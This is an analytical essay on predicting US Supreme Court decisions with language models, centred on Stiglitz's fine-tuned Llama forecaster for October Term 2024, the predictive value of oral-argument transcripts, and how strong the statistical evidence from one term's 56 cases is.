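The Supreme Court has nine permanent members, so their habits are useful information, and good advocates have always read judges' past opinions to work out what will persuade them. Habits and law also overlap. A justice who reliably follows the text of a statute has a habit that is also a legal method, so a model that learns the habit will often get the law right too. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model has learned the justice's habits or the law. The most informative cases are those where a justice's politics and legal method favor different outcomes, as they did for Alito and Thomas in *Thompson*, and each term has few of them.

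A lawyer cannot tell from such a forecast which argument is sound. If Thompson's lawyers had relied on the model, they would have given up on two justices who were open to an argument from the text of the statute. A lawyer who had read those justices' opinions on criminal statutes might have led with that argument.

What a model has learned about a justice also stops being useful when the justice leaves. A successor has not yet voted on the Court and may have written few opinions in similar cases. Avraham's team filled the gap with lower-court opinions, which is reasonable for recognising style but riskier for predicting votes, because a lower-court judge must follow Supreme Court precedents that a justice can vote to overrule. Stiglitz adds that the remaining justices may vote differently in a new coalition, so one appointment can make the record of all nine less reliable.

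The habits of nine justices don't help predict decisions in other courts, and Stiglitz has not yet tested the model on the federal courts of appeals. Even a model trained on appeals judges would be hard to use there, because three judges usually hear a case and the lawyers may not know which three until late. According to Stiglitz, the D.C. Circuit names them about two months before argument, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of argument. A lawyer writing a brief before the panel is named would have to average the predictions over every possible panel.

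Some courts do not publish individual votes. The Court of Justice of the European Union, for example, issues a single unsigned judgment without dissents, so a model has no record of how each judge voted. Stiglitz suggests that American courts could limit prediction by signing fewer opinions. Avraham's results imply that a small reduction would not hide much, because the remaining signed opinions would still give a model examples of each justice's writing.

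## A language model trained on briefs, lower-court decisions and oral argument

Stiglitz's model, which correctly predicted 46 of the 56 cases of OT2024, is the most developed attempt to forecast the Court's rulings from documents written before them. It is designed to make its prediction as oral argument ends, using only the filings and the transcript. It got five more cases right than always predicting reversal would have, but that lead disappeared when Stiglitz retrained it without the transcripts.

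### From filings to a probability

Stiglitz began with about 1,000 merits decisions, containing 9,000 votes, from October Term 2010 onward, the term in which Elena Kagan joined the Court. The Supreme Court Database contains many more, but Stiglitz expected that including older votes would make it harder to learn about the sitting justices from recent ones. For each case, Stiglitz tried to collect the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs, the amicus briefs and the argument transcript.

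The forecasting model receives only selected information from these documents. They contain much that has no bearing on the outcome, and Stiglitz argues that a model given everything would learn peculiarities of past cases that do not carry over to new ones. Stiglitz therefore prompted other language models to extract the useful points, cleaned up their answers with ordinary software, and stored them as a file of labelled fields.

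Some fields hold routine facts, such as the court below, the area of law and the procedural route to the Supreme Court. Others describe the legal stakes, such as how the justices' choice of one rule over another would affect courts and agencies. Earlier models lacked this information because the Supreme Court Database does not record it. The remaining fields record how often each justice questioned each side at oral argument, how friendly or hostile the questions were, and the order of interruptions.

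The forecasting model uses another model's notes on the briefs, so its accuracy depends on the quality of those notes. Early on, a bug garbled some of the training files. Fixing it raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, about the same as the random forest's advantage over the always-reverse rule on votes in October Term 2024.

The forecasting model is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers (weights) that Meta released for anyone to download. Stiglitz fine-tuned it on the votes of OT2010 to OT2023 and held out OT2024. For each justice in each case, the model gives a probability that the justice will vote to reverse. Training adjusts the model according to the probability it gave to the vote the justice actually cast. Adjusting all 70 billion weights would take a lot of computing, so Stiglitz used a standard method that leaves them unchanged and trains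 a much smaller set of added weights. This took three to four hours on a single chip.

Stiglitz runs the model several times for each prediction, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and averages the results. Each run in effect uses a slightly different version of the model, so the averaged probability depends less on the quirks of any one version.

Stiglitz then simulates the vote in each case 10,000 times, and the share of simulations with a majority to reverse becomes the forecast for the case. The forecast depends on whether the justices' votes are correlated. Suppose the model gives all nine justices a 60% chance of voting to reverse. If the votes are independent, at least five justices vote to reverse in 73% of simulations. If the nine always vote the same way, a majority votes to reverse in 60%.

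Stiglitz's method, a one-factor Gaussian copula, lies between these extremes. In each simulation, the program draws one random number for all the justices and another for each justice, then combines the shared number with each justice's own. A justice votes to reverse if the combined number passes a threshold, which the program sets so that the justice's overall chance of voting to reverse matches the language model's estimate. The more weight the shared number has, the more often the justices vote together. Stiglitz chose the weight using cases set aside for tuning but does not publish its value.

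One shared number can push the whole Court towards reversing or affirming, which suits a Court that decided 42% of the term's cases unanimously. It is less suited to cases where the same argument wins over Sonia Sotomayor and puts off Clarence Thomas. The simulation can reproduce that kind of split only if the justices' individual probabilities already reflect it.

### Results for October Term 2024

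The model got 74% of votes right, compared with 65% for the always-reverse rule. Its case-level precision and recall imply that it predicted "affirm" nine times and was right seven times, but missed eight other affirmances. Its "reverse" predictions were right in 39 of 47 cases.

This is an improvement for a lawyer defending a judgment. The model correctly predicted almost half of the affirmances, and most of its "affirm" predictions were right. The 2014 random forest, tested on sixty years of decisions, correctly predicted fewer than three in ten affirmances. The unweighted average of the model's F1 scores for the two outcomes was 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the always-reverse rule.

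Its probabilities also contain information about individual cases. Its Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Giving every vote or case the term's average chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23 and 0.20. Stiglitz calls 0.17 close to the scores of "superforecasters", the best performers in forecasting tournaments, but the comparison means little because the tournaments asked different questions, and easier questions produce lower scores.

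The expected calibration error was 0.058 for votes, so a stated probability was off by about six percentage points on average. For cases it was 0.09, calculated with three probability bands because there were few cases. Most of the case-level error seems to come from a general tendency to underestimate the chance of reversal. The average forecast gave the petitioner a 65% chance, but the Court reversed in 73% of cases.

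This is consistent with Stiglitz's finding that the model predicts "reverse" too often, because any probability above 50% becomes a prediction of "reverse". A case with a 55% chance of reversal is labelled "reverse", even though 55% is well below the Court's average reversal rate. The label doesn't show this, so a lawyer should ask for the probability as well.

Stiglitz reports that the model was right every time it was at least 75% confident. That is good for anyone relying on those forecasts, but it isn't quite good calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster who is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five. Stiglitz does not say how many cases were in this group, but the forecasts roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 points. That would put about 14 of the 56 cases above 75%, and a well-calibrated model would have missed about two of them.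 The same curve puts almost no cases below 25%, so the model would hardly ever have confidently predicted a win for the respondent.

Stiglitz uses these probabilities to test George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 hypothesis that parties settle cases with an obvious winner, so the cases that courts decide should be close to even. Most of the model's forecasts fall a little above 50%, and few cases look like certain losers. Allowing for the Court's habit of choosing cases to reverse, Stiglitz takes this as broad support for the hypothesis. But a model with little useful information about the cases would also give probabilities near 50%, so such a forecast could mean either that the case was close or that the model missed something decisive.

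### Results by area of law

Stiglitz reports that criminal procedure was the hardest area to predict and civil rights and due process were the easiest. The precision and recall for each area also show how often the always-reverse rule would have been right.

| Area of law, OT2024 | Cases | Always-reverse rule correct | Stiglitz's model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | 16 | 12 | 12 |
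| Judicial power | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| First Amendment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Civil rights, due process and three single-case areas | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| All | 56 | 41 | 46 |

The model was right as often as the always-reverse rule in the 26 cases on economic activity and criminal procedure. It predicted "reverse" in all 16 economic cases, as the rule does. In criminal procedure it predicted "affirm" four times and was right twice. All five of its extra correct predictions came from the other 30 cases.

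Stiglitz suggests that the law may give people the least guidance in areas where outcomes are hard to predict, and that criminal procedure may be one of those areas. Stiglitz offers two other explanations. The model may be weaker in some areas, just as language models are weaker at programming languages with few examples online. Or criminal defendants, because they face prison, may pursue long shots that a company would settle.

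The model's accuracy in an area of law depends partly on how often the Court reverses there. In the table, its 75% accuracy in economic cases just matches the reversal rate. Ranking areas by accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how clear the law is in each. A company with an economic case would have learned nothing from the model's predicted outcome, although the predicted probability might still have been informative.

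### The affirmances it missed

The model was right less often in 7–2 cases than in closer ones. It correctly predicted six of the ten 7–2 cases, compared with six of the eight 5–4 cases and eight of the nine 6–3 cases. Many 6–3 decisions split the six conservative justices from the three liberals, a pattern a model can easily learn. The FantasySCOTUS crowd had a similar record, correctly predicting half of the 7–2 cases and eight of the nine 6–3 cases.

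Most of the cases the model got wrong were affirmances. The Court affirmed in two of the term's eight 5–4 cases, and the model predicted "reverse" in both. Since it got the other six right, it must have predicted "reverse" in all eight. *Perttu v. Richards* concerned a prisoner's right to a jury, and *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* concerned a truck driver fired after a drug test. In both, Neil Gorsuch and the three liberals formed a majority with one other conservative, John Roberts in *Perttu* and Amy Coney Barrett in *Horn*. A left–right scale would not suggest either coalition.

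The model correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances, *Rivers v. Guerrero*. It missed *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, a pet food dispute in which the question was whether the case belonged in federal court. Stiglitz suggests that cases like these gave the model only weak signals, so it defaulted to predicting reversal, the Court's usual outcome.

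These figures are not quite consistent. Stiglitz names five unanimous cases that the model got wrong, but elsewhere reports 87% accuracy on the 23 unanimous decisions, which allows only three errors. The list of named cases matches the overall count of ten errors, so the mistake is more likely to be in the breakdown by vote margin. If so, the reported accuracy is too high for unanimous cases and too low for some divided ones.

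The model did best on decisions released in June, predicting about 90% of them correctly, compared with two-thirds of those from March to May. The Court tends to leave its most controversial cases until the end of the term, and Stiglitz argues that they are controversial because they divide the justices along familiar lines, not because the law is especially hard. That is plausible, but Stiglitz does not report how often the Court reversed in June, so we can't compare the 90% with the accuracy of always predicting reversal.

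A lawyer advising a client in December also doesn't know whether the ruling will come in June or how the justices will divide. *Predicting the Court*, which tested general-purpose language models on October Term 2025, found that they predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

### What questions from the bench reveal

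People were using oral argument to predict rulings long before language models could process a transcript. In a talk published in 2005, the year he became Chief Justice, John Roberts described counting the questions in the first and last cases of each argument session in the 1980 and 2003 terms. The side that received more questions lost 24 of the 28 cases, or 86%.

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, tested whether the number of questions each side receives predicts the winner, using 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. Petitioners won 62% of the time overall, 71% when they received fewer questions than the respondent, and still more than half the time (53%) when they received more. The effect was consistent, and stronger in lopsided cases.

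This makes Roberts's rule much less useful than his 86% suggests. The two groups were about the same size, so predicting that the side asked more questions would lose would have been right about 59% of the time. Counting the words in the questions instead gives about 62%, which is also what always picking the petitioner gives. The pattern of questions is evidence about a case, but it has to be combined with the base rate.

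Epstein and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for the pattern. A justice may question the weaker side harder to check whether its case is as bad as it looks, and may keep going if the answers are poor. Or the justice may already have a view and use the lawyer to make points to the other justices, who have usually not yet discussed the case. The second explanation fits later changes in the justices' behaviour. In *The New Oral Argument*, Jacobi and Sag (2019) studied 55 years of arguments and found that the justices had come to talk far more without asking more questions. They increasingly state conclusions and rebut each other, mostly while addressing the side they go on to vote against.

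Some justices' questions predict their votes better than others'. ABA Journal's *A Roberts Grilling Is Bad Sign* describes University of Kansas psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman's study of 25 arguments in cases decided 5–4. In 23 of them, Roberts asked more questions of the side he voted against. On average, he asked that side 14.3 questions and the other side 3.6. This is a very strong signal, but Wrightsman chose the cases by their final vote, which a forecaster would not have known.

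Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) combined measures of oral argument with other facts about each case in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. According to Stiglitz, their model correctly predicted 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015. But they chose the test cases at random instead of holding out later terms. The Court has also reversed in 71.4% of its cases since 2007, so the model's lead over always predicting reversal was probably small.

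Predictions based on oral argument can be badly wrong. In April 2024 the Court heard *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson*, about whether a city could punish homeless people for camping on public land. Adam Feldman, a legal analyst, had built a program that combined the transcript with the sound of the justices' voices. Before the decision, Above the Law's *Generating Predictions For Grants Pass v. Johnson Using Artificial Intelligence* reported the program's prediction that Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh would join the three liberals to affirm the ruling against the city. Both justices had spoken more to the city's lawyer than to the other side's. The Court reversed 6–3, with both of them in the majority.

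The other is *Chatrie v. United States*, about police use of phone location records. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police use warrants for such records and had not embraced the defendant's challenge (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*). The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

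Even a perfect reading of the argument would not always predict the result, because justices sometimes change their minds while drafting opinions. Feldman estimates in Above the Law that up to about 10% of votes change between the justices' first vote after argument and the final decision.

### The forecast without the argument

To measure how much the transcripts contribute, Stiglitz removed the argument fields from every file, retrained the model and tested it again on OT2024. The only other change was one fewer pass through the training data, because the retrained model began to memorise the smaller files sooner.

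| OT2024 | Always-reverse rule | Model without argument | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes correct | 65% | 70% | 74% |
| Cases correct (of 56) | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Times it predicted "affirm" | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Affirmances found (of 15) | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Without the oral argument transcripts, the model predicted 71% of cases correctly, one case fewer than always predicting reversal would have. It predicted "affirm" seven times and was wrong four times. A lawyer who consulted it before argument would have done no better than by assuming reversal, even though the model used the lower court's opinion and all the briefs. It reached 82% only with the transcripts, which are available only after argument, when the parties have paid for nearly all of the legal work.

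The briefs had some predictive value. This version got about 22 more votes right than the always-reverse rule, but it did not get more cases right. Its main weakness was in recognising votes to affirm. It found 30% of them, compared with 61% for the full model, and it relied more heavily on the fact that most votes are to reverse.

Stiglitz warns that oral argument will look more important than it is if the model it supplements is weak. That applies here because a better model of the briefs might have picked up some of the same information earlier, and the transcripts would then have added fewer than six cases.

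The transcripts improved predictions for some justices much more than for others. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Gorsuch, and modestly for Roberts and Kagan. It barely changed for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Samuel Alito, and for some it fell slightly. Without the transcripts, the model got only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes right, the same as the always-reverse rule.

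Stiglitz suggests that Sotomayor and Jackson make their views plain at oral argument, while Gorsuch's approach to law is too complicated for the model to work out from the filings. Only the Gorsuch explanation has much support, because without the transcripts the model did unusually badly on him but about as well on Sotomayor and Jackson as on other justices.

In one example, Stiglitz says the model learned that Thomas, who says little at argument, tends to vote to reverse when Sotomayor is critical of the respondent. The model may well have learned this, but judging by the small change for Thomas, it did not help much in predicting his votes in OT2024.

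Oddly, the transcripts raised the number of correctly predicted cases by six but barely improved accuracy for Barrett and Kavanaugh, who are so often in the majority. This may be because the case forecast uses the probability of each justice's vote rather than the predicted votes. If argument lowers Kavanaugh's chance of reversing from 70% to 55%, his predicted vote is still "reverse", but the forecast for the case may change to "affirm". Gorsuch's vote can also decide a case, as it did in *Perttu* and *Horn*, though the full model still got both wrong.

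The transcripts improved vote predictions in criminal procedure, First Amendment, due process and union cases. In economic, civil rights and tax cases, they made no difference or made predictions slightly worse.

Stiglitz says these results fit Roberts's view that oral argument is "terribly, terribly important", but they fit it only in part. Roberts meant that argument affects how judges decide, whereas the experiment measures how much argument tells an outsider. The transcripts would improve the forecasts just as much if every justice had decided beforehand and only revealed it through questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether argument changes votes, which matters a great deal to an advocate deciding how hard to prepare but not to a client who only wants a prediction.

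### Whether the inputs contained the answers

Stiglitz kept OT2024 out of the training data, and Llama could not have learned the term's rulings beforehand, because Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models is dated July 2024 and the term began in October. But the other language models, which turned the documents into labelled fields, are a possible source of leakage. Stiglitz describes them only as "frontier LLMs" and doesn't say when their training data ended. Stiglitz was writing publicly about the project by September 2025, after the term had finished, so a model released around then could have been trained on news of the rulings.

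When asked to describe what is at stake in a case, such a model might give more space to the considerations the Court later found persuasive, much as an opinion writer picks facts that support the ruling. Stiglitz reports no test for this, so the paper does not rule it out.

Two results suggest that any leakage through the legal fields was small. The model got *TikTok* wrong, even though the ruling was among the most widely reported of the term. The version without oral argument also used the extracted descriptions of the legal stakes but did no better than always predicting reversal, which would be hard to explain if those descriptions had revealed many outcomes.

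Hindsight is harder to rule out in the oral-argument fields, which account for the model's whole lead. It is unlikely to affect a count of a justice's questions, but it could affect whether a question is labelled friendly or hostile. Many questions could be either, and if the extracting model's training data included Gorsuch's vote, it might label his questions to match. Stiglitz could check this by repeating the extraction with a model trained before October 2024, or by keeping only the counts.

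Leakage could also have made the score too low. The extracting models probably knew many of the outcomes from OT2010 to OT2023, which are discussed in many articles and textbooks. If that knowledge affected their notes, Llama may have learned to rely on hints of the outcome that were weaker or missing in the notes for OT2024.

Forecasts of undecided cases avoid the problem, and Stiglitz has been posting them for OT2025 on a research website, reasonablemachines.io. The April 2026 paper mentions these forecasts but gives no score for them. The abstract for a July 2026 conference, held after the Court had finished the term's argued cases, still reports only OT2024 results.

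## What one term of 56 cases can prove

The published results for Stiglitz's model cover a single term, in which the model was right in 46 of 56 cases and the always-reverse rule was right in 41. We can't tell from the score alone whether that five-case lead came from skill or luck, but we can calculate how often luck would produce such a lead and how many more cases we would need to tell the difference. Except where the text names a source, the intervals, tests and sample sizes below are new calculations from published counts.

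### Somewhere between 70% and 90%

Suppose the model could be tested on an endless supply of cases like those of OT2024, and was right in a share *a* of them. Its score on any 56 of those cases would differ from *a* by chance. A 95% interval contains every value of *a* that would make the actual score of 0.821 unsurprising, which by convention means

distance between 0.821 and *a* ≤ 1.96 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) ÷ 56).

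If *a* is 0.70, the right-hand side is 0.12, and the score is just close enough above *a* to satisfy the inequality. If *a* is 0.90, the right-hand side is 0.08, and the score is just close enough below *a*. The interval therefore runs from about 70% to 90%.

The confidence interval for a model that gets 46 of 56 cases right includes 73%, the accuracy of always predicting reversal. A model whose true accuracy was 73% would get at least 46 of 56 cases right in about one term in twelve.

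### The nine cases that decide the comparison

The interval takes the rule's 73% accuracy as fixed. A case-by-case comparison is better because the model and the rule made predictions for the same 56 cases. Both predicted "reverse" in 47 cases and differed only in the nine where the model predicted "affirm". The model was right in seven of those and the rule in the other two.

If a coin toss decided whether the model or the rule got each of the nine cases right, a split at least as uneven as 7–2, in either direction, would occur in 92 of the 512 possible sequences. That gives a p-value of 0.18, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

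A different ruling in one case could have changed this result substantially. If the Court had affirmed in one of the two cases where the model wrongly predicted it would, the split would have been 8–1 and the p-value 0.04. If it had reversed in one of the seven where the model correctly predicted it would affirm, the split would have been 6–3 and the p-value 0.51. The Court decided eight cases that term by a single vote. The model's lead over the rule was 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 19.

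The same nine predictions provide much firmer evidence on an easier question, whether the model can tell affirmances from reversals at all. Nine cases picked at random from the 56 would include two or three affirmances on average, and the chance of picking seven or more is below one in a thousand. Unless the inputs reflected knowledge of the outcomes, the model had learned something about which judgments would be affirmed.

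The two results are compatible because beating the rule is harder than beating chance. The Court affirmed in 27% of the term's cases, so "affirm" predictions that were right 45% of the time would be informative. But a model has to be right in more than half of its "affirm" predictions to get more cases right than the rule. This model was right in seven of nine, or 78%, with an interval from 45% to 94%. A lawyer defending a judgment can reasonably treat an "affirm" prediction as good news, but can't yet tell whether it makes a win more likely than a loss.

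### How many terms would settle it

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to distinguish a true accuracy of 82% from a baseline of 73%. With the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n = (1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27) + 0.84 × √(0.82 × 0.18))² ÷ (0.82 − 0.73)² ≈ 176.

A version for paired comparisons gives about 156 cases, assuming that in every 56 the model keeps getting seven right that the rule gets wrong, and two wrong that the rule gets right. Either way, that is about three terms. Two might be enough with some luck, since a second 7–2 split would make the total 14–4, with a p-value of 0.03. Even if the model really is nine points better than the rule, a single term would show it at the 5% level only about one time in four.

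All of this assumes that the true lead is as large as the measured one. It may well be smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish a model that had a good term than a bad one. If the true lead is 4.5 points, proving it would take about 740 cases, or thirteen terms. The Court is unlikely to keep the same members for that long. The nine justices of the 2002 contest sat together for eleven years, which Katz and colleagues describe as one of the longest periods without a change.

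### Why 501 votes are not 501 tests

Counting votes instead of cases makes the same term look like a much bigger sample. The model got 74% of 501 votes right, against 65% for the rule. If every vote were an independent test, the p-value would be below 0.001.

But votes in the same case are not independent. Truscott and Feldman (2025), in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, report that Alito and Thomas were on the same side in 97% of cases, Jackson and Sotomayor in 94%, and Roberts and Kavanaugh in 91%. The model's identical 86% scores for Sotomayor and Jackson are therefore close to one finding counted twice. One misreading can also cause several errors. The Court upheld the TikTok law unanimously, so the model could have got up to nine votes wrong by misreading that case.

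Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent votes would carry the same information:

effective votes = votes ÷ (1 + (votes per case − 1) × ρ).

Here ρ measures how alike the votes within a case are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than votes from different cases, and 1 if every case is unanimous. Based on Stiglitz's breakdown of vote margins, two justices picked at random voted the same way about 74% of the time in OT2024. Unrelated votes with the same overall reversal rate would match about 55% of the time. That makes ρ about 0.43, so the 501 votes are equivalent to about 113 independent ones.

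The p-value for the model's lead over the rule depends on how much the model's errors cluster, which may differ from how much the votes do. It rises to about 0.11 if the errors cluster as much as the votes, and is about 0.04 if they cluster half as much. The lead on votes is probably real, but judging how strong the evidence is would require the case-by-case predictions.

Stiglitz's p-values for differences between justices have a related problem. They match the results of a standard test for two separate samples, although the nine justices voted on almost all the same cases.

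### Areas of law

Dividing 56 cases by subject leaves very few in each group.

| Area of law, OT2024 | Cases | Model correct | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | 16 | 12 | 51% to 90% |
| Judicial power | 12 | 11 | 65% to 99% |
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| Civil rights | 8 | 8 | 68% to 100% |
| First Amendment | 4 | 3 | 30% to 95% |
| Due process | 3 | 3 | 44% to 100% |

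Every interval includes the model's overall accuracy of 82%, so the table is consistent with a model that is equally accurate in all six areas.

Stiglitz calls criminal procedure the least predictable area "by a substantial margin". The model made four of its ten errors in the ten criminal procedure cases, but ten cases picked at random from the 56 would include at least four of the errors about 7% of the time. Even the 7% figure overstates the evidence, because Stiglitz singled out the worst of several areas after seeing the results, and one of them is always likely to look bad by chance. Stiglitz warns about the small numbers and calls the exercise illustrative, but also suggests that criminal procedure may be governed more by discretion than by rules, a claim that ten cases cannot support.

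### Why a test should use a whole later term

Pooling many terms and holding out cases at random would give a larger test set. Stiglitz rejects this because cases in the same term share influences, such as relations between the Court and the president, the public mood and how well the justices are getting on. A random split would put cases from the same term in both the training and test sets, giving the model information that no forecaster has when the term opens in October.

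*How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?* (Schramm, 2026) cites SCOTUSblog's finding that 22.7% of OT2025 cases were decided 6–3 along ideological lines, up from 9% a term earlier. A model trained on a random half of the OT2025 cases would learn the higher rate and apply it to the other half.

Randomly assigning votes, instead of cases, to the training and test sets would be worse, because the model might train on eight votes in a case and then predict the ninth. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted 83% of votes correctly using only that information.

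Using earlier rulings from the same term is fair if the model uses them in the order they were issued, because a lawyer forecasting a case in March knows what the Court decided in December. Katz and colleagues are stricter than necessary, since their random forest trained only on earlier terms, apart from updating the time since argument.

A live forecaster's score partway through a term also depends on the order of decisions. By late June 2026, more than half of the Court's 46 decisions had been unanimous, according to KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026), but a dozen were still to come, and the last decisions of a term are rarely unanimous. A score from early June would have left out many of the cases that clients and reporters cared about most.

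### A Court that keeps changing

Three terms of testing would be enough only if the Court behaved in much the same way throughout. Some of the apparent change between terms is probably chance. In Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, the share of judgments overturned ranges from 62.7% in OT2011 to 81.8% in OT2021. Always predicting reversal would have been as accurate in OT2021 as Stiglitz's model was in OT2024. But if every case since 2007 had had the same 71% chance of reversal, the annual rate would still have varied with a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with an actual figure of a little under 6. Law360 reports that the justices faulted circuit judges less often in OT2025, which may or may not be the start of a trend.

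The rise in ideological splits is only slightly better evidence of change. The percentages correspond to about 6 cases in OT2024 and 15 in OT2025, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. KION reports an average of nearly 14% for 2020 to 2024, so OT2024 probably had unusually few such splits, which makes OT2025 look more unusual than it was.

Other changes are real and hard to anticipate. Stiglitz's examples are administrative law, which could go from a technical subject to the centre of partisan disputes, and reproductive rights, where settled law can become unsettled. A model trained on the justices' votes in agency cases from a time when few people cared about such cases may wrongly predict the same justices' votes now.

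The justices also choose which cases they hear, so the mix of cases a model has to predict can change, as can the way the justices decide them. They now take about a third as many cases as in the 1980s, and the mix of lower courts those cases come from has changed too. Ballotpedia counts 26 from the Ninth Circuit and 5 from the Fifth in OT2010, compared with 4 and 13 in OT2024.

A rise in summary reversals could make the always-reverse rule less accurate. Vladeck counts eight in OT2025 by June, after two in the previous term and none in the one before. These are presumably cases in which the justices thought the lower court was plainly wrong. If the Court decides such cases without argument, the cases left for argument will be closer, and the reversal rate among them should fall. Removing eight reversals from OT2024's argued cases, for example, would have cut the rate from 73% (41 of 56)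 to 69% (33 of 48).

New justices cause the most obvious break with past terms, but Jackson's votes were among the easiest to predict, even though she joined the Court in 2022 and the training data included only two terms of her votes. It probably helped that she votes much like Sotomayor, for whom the model had fourteen terms of votes. A new justice without such a close ally would be harder to predict.

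A model trained only on recent terms has few cases to learn from, but adding older terms means training it partly on the votes of justices who have left the Court. Stiglitz went back only to OT2010, yet roughly three in ten of the votes used for training came from justices who have since left.

In Stiglitz's reruns of the older algorithms, the 2002 trees got one more case right when trained on fourteen terms instead of two, with some other adjustments. The random forest, trained on about 80,000 votes, got two more right than the fourteen-term trees. These differences are far too small to show which training period is best, so anyone who picks a starting year by comparing scores on one term is mostly fitting noise.

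### Similar scores in other tests

Stiglitz acknowledges that 56 cases are few but points out that the older models scored about as well on OT2024 as in their original tests. This suggests that the term was not unusually easy and that the new model's higher score reflects a real improvement.

The first half of this is fair, since the retrained forest and trees both came within about five points of their original case scores. But models of this kind predict "reverse" most of the time, so their scores mainly follow the reversal rate, which was close to average in OT2024. Those scores are weak evidence of whether that term's affirmances were unusually easy to predict, and the new model's whole lead comes from predicting affirmances correctly.

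The model's reported lead over the human crowd, 82% to 76%, is even weaker evidence. The model was right in 46 of 56 cases and the FantasySCOTUS players in 42 of 55. Even if the model had been right wherever the two disagreed, a lead of four cases would have a p-value of 0.125. In Stiglitz's breakdown of 54 cases by vote margin, the lead is only 44 to 42. The model and the players got the same share right among unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 decisions. Their records on the same cases are so similar that they don't independently confirm each other.

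Results from a different term are more useful, because they come from new cases. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues, who prompted general-purpose language models to predict OT2023. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly below the crowd. Ballotpedia's reversal rate for that term is 71%. This is some evidence that language models can beat the rule by more than the older algorithms did. But 82% is the best result from several models, and any model trained after mid-2024 could have learned the rulings from its training data.

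In a much larger test of 7,700 cases, the 2014 version of the random forest beat always predicting reversal by only about four points. That forest had neither the briefs nor the argument transcripts, so a language model that uses both could reasonably do better. Together, these results make it likely that Stiglitz's model beats always predicting reversal, but a lawyer planning for next term should expect a lead of less than nine points.

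### Federal appeals courts

Stiglitz sees the federal courts of appeals as the natural next step, because they decide more cases and are more constrained by precedent and hierarchy. The larger number of cases would make it much easier to prove that a model works. In Agrawal and colleagues' study of appeals from trial courts, the appeals courts affirmed 78% of the time. Showing that a model with 81% accuracy does better than always predicting affirmance would take about 1,450 test cases. That is as many as the Supreme Court decides in 26 terms, but only about a tenth of the cases in that study.

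The effect of precedent is less clear. When a settled rule decides a case, the result should be easier to predict, but lawyers can also predict it more easily without a model. Most of these cases end in affirmance, so a model could be highly accurate without improving much on always predicting affirmance. To be useful, it would have to identify the minority of appeals that succeed.

Precedent can also change suddenly. According to Schramm, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* created a new test that plaintiffs suing under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act will find almost impossible to meet. A model trained on earlier voting rights appeals would have learned from outcomes under the old test.

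The judges are a further difficulty because a court with twelve of them can form 220 panels of three. If the court decided 1,000 cases a year, each panel would hear four or five. Each judge would hear about 250, enough to learn something about that judge's habits, but a lawyer can use that knowledge only after learning who is on the panel. Stiglitz reports that the Eighth Circuit names the panel about a month before argument, and many other circuits one or two weeks before.

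The same testing method can be used for other courts. That means training on earlier years, testing on a later one, counting cases as well as votes, and comparing the model with always predicting the more common outcome on the same cases. The 82% result and what the model learned about the nine justices apply only to the Supreme Court. The model also tends to predict "reverse" when the signal is weak, which would seriously hurt its accuracy in a court that usually affirms.

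## General-purpose language models on cases not yet decided

Most lawyers will upload the briefs to a model they already pay for and ask who will win, rather than fine-tune a model on fifteen terms of filings as Stiglitz did. This takes minutes, and the answer comes with reasons. It is hard to know how far to trust the answer, because the model's training text includes the Court's past opinions and years of commentary on them. A lawyer who tests the method on well-known old cases will therefore get excellent results, but they are almost no guide to how it will do on a pending case.

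### Cases the model already knows

In the profile experiment by Zheng and colleagues, models given no profile seemed to recall most of the Court's rulings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer as the Court in 97% of the cases. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.7 models, the score rose from 77% for Flash to 85% for Plus and 92% for Max. This rise is consistent with recall, because larger models generally retain more of their training text, but they also reason better.

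A model does not have to remember every ruling to look skilful. Suppose it remembers a share *r* of the cases in a test and predicts reversal in all the others. If the remembered cases are typical, then

score = r + (1 − r) × reversal rate.

With a reversal rate of 71%, a model that remembers 38% of the rulings and knows nothing about the rest will score 82%.

This matters for a test by Amit Haim and colleagues, cited by Stiglitz, in which ready-made models predicted 76% to 82% of the OT2023 cases correctly. The reversal rate that term was also 71%, so a model that had memorised one in six rulings and predicted reversal in the rest would have scored 76%.

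The Supreme Court issued its October Term 2023 rulings between late 2023 and the start of July 2024. Only models trained on text from before the rulings can be tested on them fairly, and those models are now old and weak. A newer model's score will reflect both recall of the rulings and skill at predicting them, in unknown proportions.

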